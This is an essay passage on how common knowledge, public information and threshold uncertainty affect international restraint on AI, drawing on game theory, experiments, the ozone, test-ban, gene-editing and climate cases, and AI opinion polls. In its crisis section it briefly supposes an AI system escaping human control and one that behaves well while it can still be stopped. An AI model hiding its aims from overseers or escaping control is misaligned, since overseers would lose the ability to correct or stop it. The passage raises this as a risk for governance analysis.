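*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a possibility nobody takes seriously can still prevent two sides from coordinating. In a version with two governments and invented numbers, there is an even chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and only the first government can find out. Carrying on is always worth 0 to a government. Holding back is worth 1 if the system is dangerous and the other government also holds back, and −2 otherwise. A government that knows the system is dangerous should therefore hold back only if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will.

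If the first government finds a danger, its computer automatically sends a warning. The second government's computer confirms that the warning has arrived, the first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each government then sees how many messages its own computer sent and makes its choice.

1. If the first government finds no danger, it carries on, because holding back would certainly cost it 2.
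2. If the second government receives nothing, either there is no danger or the warning got lost. The first explanation is about 99 per cent likely, so it carries on.
3. Suppose the first government sends a warning and hears nothing back. Either the warning got lost, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost. The warning is slightly more likely to be the missing message, at 50.25 per cent, because the confirmation could get lost only if the warning had arrived. If the warning is missing, the second government will carry on. The first government can therefore be at most 49.75 per cent sure that the second will hold back, so it carries on too.
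4. Suppose the second government receives the warning, confirms it and hears nothing more. It is 50.25 per cent likely that its confirmation got lost, in which case the first government will carry on. So the second government carries on as well.

The same reasoning applies to every later message. On average the computers send a hundred messages before one gets lost, but both governments would carry on even after a thousand. By then both know about the danger, know that the other knows, and so on through many more levels. But one of them still cannot tell whether the last message or the one before it got lost, and in Aumann's test that doubt links their situation, one message at a time, to the case in which there is no danger. If the danger were common knowledge, both could hold back and gain 1.

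Rubinstein called his own example paradoxical, and it is hard to believe that officials would ignore a danger after fifty confirmations, because real people do not reason through fifty steps. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, found that the two-player result also holds for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together. A series of regional AI summits may therefore achieve less than one meeting that everyone attends.

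### How sure is sure enough

The solution is to require less than certainty. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, call a fact common p-belief if everyone thinks it at least p likely, everyone thinks it at least p likely that everyone thinks so, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can behave almost exactly as they would with common knowledge. Cedric Paternotte's *Being realistic about common knowledge* argues that a realistic version of Lewis's account is formally equivalent to common p-belief.

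We can check for it by looking for an event that makes everyone at least p sure of the fact and at least p sure that the event has occurred. A fire alarm is such an event, because anyone who hears it can be nearly certain that the rest of the building hears it too. The electronic mail game contains no such event for any p above one half. However many messages have got through, one government always thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other has not received its last message.

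*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) solves the problem by adding a mediator who informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each government one warning, and each warning has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. A government that receives its warning is 99 per cent sure that the other has received one too, far more than the two thirds it needs. Both can then hold back, which they could not do even after a thousand confirmations.

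The higher the required confidence, the higher p has to be, so when a danger barely outweighs the gain from racing, only a warning that almost nobody could have missed is enough.

### Why public information has more influence

In practice, each government forms its own rough estimate of how dangerous a system is. Economists model this with global games, in which every player gets a slightly inaccurate private reading of the facts and knows that the others' readings differ a little from its own. Suppose two governments will each hold back if their own reading of the danger is above some cut-off. A government whose reading is exactly at the cut-off thinks its rival's is equally likely to be above or below it, so it is only 50 per cent sure that the rival will hold back. Restraint is then possible only if the confidence each government needs in the other's restraint is below 50 per cent. In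 the RAND example, common knowledge of the danger could sustain restraint even when the confidence needed is 64 per cent.

A public report helps because it tells each reader something about the other readers as well as about the danger. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much extra influence this gives it. In their model, many people each try to choose an action that suits the facts and is also close to what others choose. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much they care about matching the others. Let α be the precision of a public signal and β the precision of each person's private signal, where precision is a measure of accuracy. The weight each person puts on the public signal is then

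α / (α + β(1 − r))

If the public signal and each person's own signal are equally accurate and people do not care about matching each other, the public signal gets half the weight. If r, which measures how much they care about matching, is 0.8, it gets 83 per cent. People give it the extra weight because they know that everyone else has seen it, even though they don't think it is more accurate than their own.

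The public signal has the same influence when it is wrong. If a public report overstates a danger by 12 points on some scale, the average response will be 6 points too high when r is 0, and 10 when r is 0.8. An equal understatement would make the response too low by the same amount. Private mistakes tend to cancel out across a large group, but everyone who reads the report shares its mistake. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) finds more generally that people respond more strongly to public information when each gains from doing what the others do, and that this makes their combined behaviour more volatile.

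Morris and Shin concluded that more public information can leave people worse off. Lars Svensson replied in a paper whose subtitle calls their result "actually pro transparency, not con". By Morris and Shin's own formulas, making a public signal more accurate does harm only if private signals are more than eight times as precise as the public one. Their measure of welfare also counts only how well people's actions suit the facts, not the value of coordination itself. In an AI race, mutual restraint could be very valuable, so the case for publishing is stronger than in their model, provided the report is accurate.

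### What people do in experiments

People respond to the difference between knowing something and knowing it in common. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, tested this with an online game. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. One player was a butcher and the other a baker. Each could work alone for a modest but certain profit, or try to make hot dogs with the other, which paid more but only if both chose it.

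The experimenters varied how the players learned that working together would pay. With private knowledge, a player knew this but did not know whether the partner did. With shared knowledge, a messenger informed both, and a player knew that the partner knew. Some players also knew that the partner knew that they knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the news to the whole market. Kyle Thomas reports in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) that about 15 per cent of players tried to work together with private knowledge, 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent with common knowledge. A player who needed to be two thirds sure of her partner would therefore have been right to take the risk with common knowledge, but not with shared knowledge.

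These effects are large, but the game was an easy case because the stakes were small and neither player could gain by letting the other down. Thomas describes coordination as "a knowledge problem rather than a motivation problem". The butcher and the baker had only the knowledge problem, while companies and governments racing to build AI may well have both.

No one can hold an endless series of beliefs in mind, so people must recognise common knowledge in some other way. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people look for events that everyone can see everyone else witnessing. In one of their studies, 57 people watched cartoons in which two security guards are in a library and a student spills coffee. The researchers then asked whether one guard had reason to believe a sentence with eighteen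 layers of "she knows that I'm aware that she realizes", which nobody could have followed. When the guards had seen the spill in full view of each other, 89.5 per cent of participants agreed that he did.

When the guards had watched from behind bookshelves, unaware of each other, 17.5 per cent of people still agreed, mistaking private knowledge for common knowledge. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, until the third noticed. The samples were small and the stories trivial, but the error matters for anyone trying to spread a warning. Someone who has followed the AI debate for years may assume everybody already knows what the experts fear, and see no need to announce it.

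Steven Pinker, who worked on both papers, brought this research to a wider audience in his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows*. According to New Books Network's summary, the book describes both how people create common knowledge and the lengths to which they go to avoid it. People hint at things they could say plainly, so that both sides can go on as if nothing had been said. This complicates Harris's hope, because two company heads may each know that the other is frightened and still prefer not to discuss it openly. If they did, each would have to explain why he was carrying on.

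### What makes knowledge common, and what prevents it

In a TED talk the day before Harris's, *How Common Knowledge Shapes the World*, Pinker (2025) explained common knowledge with the story of the emperor's new clothes. Everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when a boy says so where everyone can hear, they learn that the others know it too. The political scientist Michael Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies work in a similar way. People at a coronation see the new king, and they also see thousands of others accepting him.

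Chwe explains some advertising in the same way. People want a computer that others will also buy, because software and advice will then be easier to find. Viewers who see a computer advertised during the Super Bowl know that tens of millions of others are watching too. If the same number of people saw the advertisement across a hundred small programmes, they would learn just as much about the computer but know much less about who else had seen it. For the same reason, a single broadcast about AI that everyone knows everyone watched could do more than many separate articles.

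Fear of speaking first can stop knowledge from becoming common even in one room. In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for people hiding what they want because of what they think others will say. Their silence misleads everyone else. Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all want to slow down. The first will say so whatever happens, the second will speak once one person has spoken, the third once two have, and so on. All ten will speak. But if the second researcher is slightly more timid and waits for two people, only the first will ever speak. A visitor would think the staff were in revolt in the first case and content in the second, even though their beliefs are almost identical in both.

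Governments can keep knowledge from becoming common. Kurtulmus, in *Learning from the Enemies of Freedom*, describes China's censorship as a way to deny citizens the common knowledge they would need to act together. In Persuasion's *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, Pinker explains that demonstrations threaten such a government because protesters can see one another and know that they are seen, and people who had only pretended to be loyal begin to join them.

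Separate languages and news media can leave two countries with the same information but very little common knowledge, even without censorship. Americans who watch a televised hearing about AI can assume that many other Americans have heard about it. They have little idea whether Chinese officials read about it, in what translation, or with what commentary. Those Chinese officials may know exactly what was said but have no way of knowing whether American officials realise that they took it seriously.

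### Warnings in one country or behind closed doors

A warning published in one country can become common knowledge there but remain, at best, mutual knowledge between that country and its rivals. A rival government can help by publicly acknowledging the warning. A joint statement by both governments would be better still, because each would see the other endorse it. Two separate statements with the same wording would leave more doubt about whether either government had noticed the other's.

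Even a joint statement makes only the words common knowledge. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, a waiter spills gravy on a guest's dress and says it was his fault. His apology works only because the guest can assume he means it. A government cannot assume this about a rival's promise to hold back. In RAND's game, a country that intends to accelerate still gains if its rival holds back, so it would make the same promise as a country that intended to keep it. Aumann conjectured that in games with this structure, players learn nothing from an agreement to cooperate about what the others will do.

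Charness tested Aumann's conjecture in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* and found it too pessimistic. Players mostly failed to reach the best outcome when no one could send a message, but coordinated very well when one player could tell the other what he would do before making his choice. Talk can evidently help even when the speaker has a motive to mislead. But these were laboratory subjects in a game where both did best by cooperating, and military planners would have much more to lose by believing a false promise.

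The effect of a secret warning depends on who hears it. A classified briefing to one government doesn't change what its rival believes. But when rivals meet privately, they hear the same evidence and watch each other hear it, so they can leave with common knowledge of the danger. If those few people could decide the matter by themselves, they would not need to tell anyone else. But if they need legislators to pass a law or companies to accept a limit, secrecy will deprive them of the shared public understanding that could help them win that cooperation. Secrecy also lets each of them later deny having agreed with the others.

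### What common knowledge cannot do

Common knowledge helps people choose between stable outcomes, but it does not remove the gain from defecting. Hume gave the example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in the whole harvest, and both would be better off helping each other. But the farmer whose corn ripens later realises that once her neighbour has had her help, he will have nothing to gain by returning it. So she refuses to help him, he refuses to help her, and part of each crop rots in the field.

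Both farmers understand their situation. Each knows what the other stands to gain and that the other will act on it, so she can predict that her neighbour will not return the favour. In a longer exchange of favours, some doubt about whether the other person was so calculating might have kept them helping each other for a while. *Common knowledge and interactive behaviors* (Koessler, 2000), a survey of the field, shows that common knowledge can do harm as well as good in cooperation problems. Telling the farmers again how much corn they are losing would not save any of it. They need a contract that makes the neighbour pay if he stays at home, or the prospect of needing each other again next year.

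## Ozone, nuclear tests, gene editing and climate: when shared knowledge led to restraint

Harris thinks countries have already escaped traps like the farmers', and he cites nuclear testing, the editing of human embryos and the ozone layer. He concedes that AI is much harder. The three cases would still be good evidence for his argument if understanding came first in each and led to restraint. Climate change is evidence against it, because governments have understood that danger for decades and have done far less about it.

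### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Manufacturers used to put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap, stable and harmless to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine. One atom of chlorine can destroy a great many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 representatives of 24 nations signed a treaty in Montreal to limit CFCs, according to EBSCO's *U.N. Agreement Protects Ozone Layer*.

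Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer when countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told a Senate committee how weak the evidence had been in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and scientists' models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing levels of emissions. British scientists had reported a seasonal "hole" over Antarctica in 1985, but most researchers considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes the 1985 report as a finding that CFCs were to blame, which makes the science sound more settled than Benedick remembers it. The proof came in March 1988, six months after the signing,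 when an international panel found that ozone had thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's chronology, *Additional Dates of Interest*, puts the loss at 1.7 to 3 per cent.

Governments also disagreed about the danger. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls, and Benedick's team once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French maker of CFCs. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a rich man's problem and needed a rich man's solution. The American public was not especially alarmed either. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, cites a poll from the winter after the signing in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth among 28 environmental problems.

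DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, had changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change to money as well as science. In the 1970s American consumers turned against spray cans that contained CFCs, and the American government then banned them, but European governments did not. American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, and DuPont learned that holding back alone was expensive. After inflation, the price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade.

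By 1986 DuPont had reasons to want all CFC producers to limit production together. Its scientists had concluded that growing production would significantly deplete ozone, and its managers expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few rivals had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for the substitutes. That September the company endorsed international limits.

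DuPont was now in a coordination game. It would lose by stopping CFC production alone but could gain if every producer stopped, with much of the gain coming from sales of substitutes. It could therefore favor a collective stop without being very alarmed about ozone. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, DuPont's representatives told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis. Scientific evidence still affected the company's decisions. When scientists lowered their estimates of the damage in the early 1980s, the threat of regulation receded and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. In March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, after scientists had announced proof of ozone loss, the company said it would phase them out.

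The treaty also made staying outside expensive, because its members agreed to stop trading in CFCs with non-members. An outsider lost more customers and suppliers each time another country signed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, call these trade restrictions a good example of strategic enforcement. India and China delayed ratifying because of the cost of substitutes, and EBSCO credits a fund for developing countries with getting reluctant ones to join. In 1990, 93 nations agreed to ban most ozone-destroying chemicals.

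Shared knowledge did help, though not in the way Harris describes. Before the negotiations, about 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year writing a joint assessment of nearly 1,100 pages. Benedick calls an accepted body of data the prerequisite for a political solution. The assessment gave negotiators a common account of what scientists knew and did not know, although it could not establish with certainty that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. The negotiators then set up permanent expert panels and wrote a treaty that they could tighten as the evidence came in. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* contrasts this approach with the 1985 Vienna Convention, which covered research and monitoring but included no controls. Governments eventually extended the list of controlled chemicals from 8 to more than 90.

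They were also lucky. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled, from 0.6 to 2 parts per billion, without visibly affecting ozone. Then it crossed an unexpected threshold, and the springtime ozone layer collapsed. American and Japanese satellites passed overhead, but their software discarded such low readings as errors. By the time anyone understood the danger, the hole had been growing for years. The treaty also failed to limit some of the substitutes, called hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to limit them until 2016.

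### Nuclear tests: the race moved underground

The test ban fits Harris's account better, because the public knew about a real harm and governments responded to it. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded over Bikini Atoll with more than twice the force its designers expected. Radioactive dust fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. Researchers later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth. Thousands of scientists signed a petition against testing. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

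The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 came nine years after the 1954 Bikini test. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had already stopped testing once, in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. Neither government knew less about fallout in 1961 than it had in 1958. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and both countries could now test underground, so they could stop testing in the open air and still develop new weapons.

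The negotiators had hoped to ban underground tests too. But seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. So they banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. The 1963 treaty did not set up the infrastructure for mutual monitoring and enforcement that Harris says people then built. The worldwide network of sensors came with the comprehensive test ban of 1996, which has never entered into force.

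France and China did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States carried out about two thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing, but did so underground. The treaty greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but it did not stop the arms race. An AI agreement that limited only what companies release to the public could easily have a similar result, with development continuing out of public view.

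### Gene editing: separate rules and little to gain

Harris's account of gene editing is the least accurate of the three. Heritable editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that later generations inherit. Harris says that once the risk of unintended "off-target" changes became clear, "even the US and China coordinated to prevent that kind of research". The two governments have no agreement on the subject.

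The United States and China each made their own rules. At the end of 2015 Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that involves a deliberately edited embryo, and it has kept renewing the ban. Chinese guidelines already forbade pregnancies from edited embryos but carried no serious punishment. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, including many in China. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Neither country has banned laboratory research on edited embryos altogether, although the American government does not fund it.

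Scientists came closest to coordinating. In December 2015 the national academies of the United States and China and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to edit embryos for pregnancy until researchers had resolved safety problems, such as off-target changes, and there was broad agreement in society. After He's announcement, a committee of the World Health Organization recommended ways of overseeing the technology, and the organisers of a later summit repeated that heritable editing remained unacceptable. None of these statements binds a government, and scientists' common knowledge of the danger did not stop He from acting three years after the Washington summit.

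Most others have held back, at least in public, but they give up very little by doing so. Couples who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having a clinic screen their embryos. A government that wanted stronger soldiers would have to wait about twenty years for them to grow up, and a doctor who broke the rules could lose his licence or go to prison. In the RAND model's terms, the gain from racing is close to zero, so even a modest fear is enough to prevent a race. If that gain grew, the restraint might not last. In 2025 American investors began to fund start-ups that hope to edit embryos.

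### Climate: clarity without much restraint

Governments have had a joint scientific account of climate change since 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. They signed a treaty in 1992, but the world now emits over 60 per cent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels each year than it did in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries pledged to do less than their own goal requires. The scientists who advised them were far surer of their case than those who advised the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why governments have done less about climate change.

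Cost explains much of the difference between ozone and climate. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical, and CFCs were only a small part of the price of a refrigerator. Fossil fuels run most of the world's transport, industry and heating, and for decades the alternatives were expensive. A country also pays the whole cost of cutting its emissions but gets only a small share of the benefit. Companies and regions that depend on coal and oil know what they would lose, while the people who would gain are spread across the world and many are not yet born. No climate treaty has punished non-members the way the Montreal Protocol did.

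The possibility of sudden collapse offers a different explanation. If warming does its damage gradually, countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how a catastrophic threshold could turn this into a coordination game. If staying below the threshold requires all the largest emitters to cut emissions, any one of them that doesn't would bring the catastrophe on itself. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe." But the deterrent works only if countries know roughly where the threshold is.

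### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. For their 2014 paper, 500 students played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups in each version. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions, and could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would end up owing money. Before buying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

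Suppose the threshold is exactly 150. If each player buys fifteen chips, each goes home with €32.50. If nobody buys any, each goes home with €16. Once the others have bought their share, a player who buys one fewer chip saves €0.95 but loses €15, so it would be foolish to cheat.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. If the group has reached that range, buying one chip fewer still saves €0.95 but raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. Each player is tempted to buy less, and so is everyone else. In general, if the range is R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying only when

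15/R ≥ 0.95

The players are therefore in a coordination game if R is at most about 15.8, and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is larger. Yet even with the widest range, all ten would do far better if they bought every chip, because each would then be sure of €30.

| Where the threshold might be | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
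| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Outcomes worsened sharply between the second and third rows. With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape the catastrophe still had at least a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With a range ten chips wider, every group suffered it. The players knew how large the loss would be, knew that the others knew it too, and could announce their intentions, but this did not prevent the catastrophe once the range was too wide.

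Barrett and Dannenberg tested an earlier version of the game in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). People cooperated just as well when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, and cooperation collapsed only when they were unsure what threshold would trigger it. Two versions of the game in the 2014 paper have the same figures as the 2012 paper, so the papers may share some data and should not count as two fully independent tests.

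In a later, longer game played in Australia, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*) gave 240 people $40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, players could pay into a common account, and a group that fell short of the threshold lost 90 per cent of whatever its members had left. When players knew that the threshold was $120, 90 per cent of groups reached it. The figure was 30 per cent when they knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, the researchers unexpectedly told some groups given this wide range that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70 per cent of those groups reached $120. With so few groups, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be chance, but the warning clearly increased what people paid in the later rounds. A vaguer warning,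 of $84 to $156, had no clear effect.

These were small games with students and university staff, and a government might respond differently to a real catastrophe. But they show a problem with global clarity that Harris does not discuss. People may all know that disaster lies beyond some threshold and still cross it, because each can tell himself that one more step is probably safe. The uncertainty in AI is far greater than in any of these games. Researchers disagree about how capable a system would have to be before people lost control of it, and some doubt that such a point exists. In similar experiments, cooperation was especially poor when players did not even know how likely each possible threshold was. A company about to train its next model can agree that AI might end in disaster and still reasonably believe that this model won't cause it.

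The formula offers some hope, because players can tolerate a wider range of possible thresholds when the loss is larger. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the loss would have had to be €95 instead of €15 for cooperation to hold in theory. Someone who considers human extinction thousands of times worse than losing a race might therefore stop well before the threshold, even with only a rough idea of where it was. The 2012 result does not contradict this, because Barrett and Dannenberg varied how precisely players knew the size of the loss rather than increasing it.

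Governments could also set a limit themselves, as they did when they adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2 °C. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, scientists do not hold that 2 °C is where the danger begins. An agreed limit gives everyone something to aim for, but slightly exceeding it brings no sudden disaster, so someone has to enforce it with penalties. Better science might not remove the need for penalties. Barrett told Climate Central, a news organisation, that researchers could never get the uncertainty about climate thresholds close to zero.

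### Whether it takes a crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that international regimes have rarely come from foresight alone. They think AI governance has stalled because the main countries and companies gain too much from competing, and that better summits will not change this. They argue that a crisis might, because it makes doing nothing less attractive and weakens the people who can normally block a decision.

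After the nuclear accident at Chernobyl in April 1986, governments took only until September to adopt conventions on giving early notice of accidents and helping one another, which Cold War tensions had held up. They negotiated at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the world's banks and agreed on new rules, Basel III, for how much capital banks must hold. Wilkinson and colleagues think this response worked because all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the failures had spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act.

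COVID-19 was a larger shock than either, but it produced little that would help with the next one. Governments disputed where the virus came from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no power to make them cooperate. In 2017 WannaCry, a malicious program, locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries. Britain reorganised its own defences in response, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is plain, it hurts every major power alike, and institutions and trusted experts are already in place. They want governments to draft agreements in advance, as American officials did with limits on hydrofluorocarbons years before other countries would accept them.

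The cases are few, and Wilkinson and colleagues do not claim to have surveyed every crisis. The Montreal Protocol is a partial exception. Benedick calls it preventive action rather than a response to existing harm. Yet the discovery of the ozone hole broke a political stalemate, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe the discovery as a political trigger even though it had not settled the science. Similar shocks preceded the test ban and the tightening of Chinese law on embryos. People did not have to live through the disaster they feared most in any of these cases. A nuclear test that went wrong, an ozone hole over Antarctica and the birth of two gene-edited babies were enough to make an abstract danger vivid.

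A strategy of waiting for a crisis assumes that people will be able to respond afterwards, as they could after Chernobyl and the banking collapse. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, or helped someone release a pathogen that killed most of the population, there might be nobody left who could write better rules. A smaller accident could come first and serve as a warning. The attack on Hugging Face did this for Amodei, though it hurt one company and did not threaten every major power at once. But smaller accidents will not necessarily come before larger ones, and some dangers give no early sign. Chlorine built up over Antarctica for decades before it had any effect, and an AI system that behaved well while people could still stop it would also give no warning. Draft treaties and crisis plans are still worth having in case a warning does come.

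### What separates the successes from the failure, and where AI stands

Agreement about the facts does not explain why some of these cases led to more restraint than others. Climate scientists have agreed more than ozone scientists did in 1987, but their agreement has led to less restraint. Other differences between the cases match these outcomes better.

| | Ozone | Tests in the open air | Heritable gene editing | Climate | AI |
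|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What restraint costs | Little, with substitutes coming | Little, with tests underground | Very little | A great deal | A great deal |
| Whose agreement is essential | A few producers and their governments | Three nuclear powers | Each country's own regulators | Most large economies | A few companies and at least two governments |
| Whether outsiders can see a breach | Mostly | Yes | Not reliably | Mostly | Not reliably |
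| What happens to those who refuse | They lose trade | Nothing | Prison or loss of licence in some countries | Little | Little |

AI resembles climate change in how much restraint would cost. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, while Wilkinson and colleagues put private investment in AI in the United States at $110 billion a year. The figures measure different things, and prices have risen since the 1980s, but the gap is very large. AI also has no obvious substitute that would give a government or a company most of what it wants from the strongest systems without the danger. A developer with an unusually safe system might profit from rules that its rivals would find hard to meet, as DuPont did. But European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes, and competitors would probably be just as suspicious of an AI company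 that asked for limits.

The number of parties is much more favourable for AI, since five companies and two governments could settle a great deal between them. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017), in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, describe growing interest in deals among a few countries as a step towards wider ones. They cite a joint US-Chinese announcement on emissions that many people believe spurred others to act. But a small group helps only if its members are willing. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues judged that the United States had no incentive to limit its companies by treaty, and that China could not let outsiders examine how its models work.

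Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for ozone or nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive traces that other countries can collect, and CFCs accumulate in the air, where anyone can measure them. But a company can train and use a dangerous model inside an ordinary data centre. The 1963 test-ban negotiators left out whatever they could not observe. If AI negotiators did the same, they might have to leave out the internal uses that worry Amodei most.

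The Montreal Protocol's trade penalties are the most promising part of it to copy for AI. The protocol cut off trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it. The most advanced AI depends on chips from very few companies, so countries that agreed on limits could likewise refuse to sell chips to those that didn't join. This would only work if joining reliably restored the supply. The United States has already restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead of it, so Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether they would get the chips even if they signed.

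## What the public believes about AI risk, and whether it affects deployment

Restraining AI would be expensive, and an elected government is unlikely to accept the cost unless voters want it to. In a democracy, Harris's argument therefore depends partly on the public taking the danger seriously, and on its view reaching whoever decides when and where companies may deploy AI.

### Worry, curiosity and the way pollsters ask

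Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 37 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed more than 41,000 adults outside the United States (Pew Research Center, *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries*, 2026). In the median country, 37 per cent were mainly concerned and 41 per cent felt both equally. The mainly excited outnumbered the mainly concerned only in Israel (Pew Research Center, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026).

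Gallup and Microsoft surveyed a different set of 37 countries, with at least 1,000 people in each. Cave reports in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* that an average of 72 per cent of respondents felt curious, happy or excited about AI, while 41 per cent felt worried, sad or angry. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

Most of this disagreement comes from how the questions were asked. Pew made people weigh concern against excitement, while Gallup let them name several feelings and counted curiosity as positive, although people can be curious about something that frightens them. Curiosity was the most common answer. According to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, 64 per cent of people in the median country were curious, but only 39 per cent were happy and 34 per cent excited. A third polling company,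 Ipsos, found excitement and nervousness almost equal worldwide, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that the same people often feel both.

In an older and larger study, researchers at Melbourne Business School and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries about trust in AI between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* reports that 66 per cent used AI regularly, 46 per cent were willing to trust it, and 70 per cent thought it needed regulation.

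### Where people worry most

People in rich Western countries worry most about AI. Gallup found that 74 per cent of Americans who had heard of AI were worried by it, the highest figure in its survey, followed by 67 per cent in the Netherlands, 64 per cent in Canada and 63 per cent in Britain. Wealth alone does not explain this, since South Korea is also rich. South Koreans are among the most likely people in the world to expect AI to destroy jobs, but Pew Research Center found that 61 per cent were equally concerned and excited, and another 21 per cent were mainly excited.

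Gallup surveyed China in 2026, although Pew did not, and found that 93 per cent of respondents there who knew of AI expected it to help their country, compared with 36 per cent in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have hidden their doubts about a technology their government promotes. But in Nigeria and Israel, where people can criticise the government more freely, more than two thirds of respondents expected AI to improve daily life, so fear of speaking out cannot explain all of the optimism.

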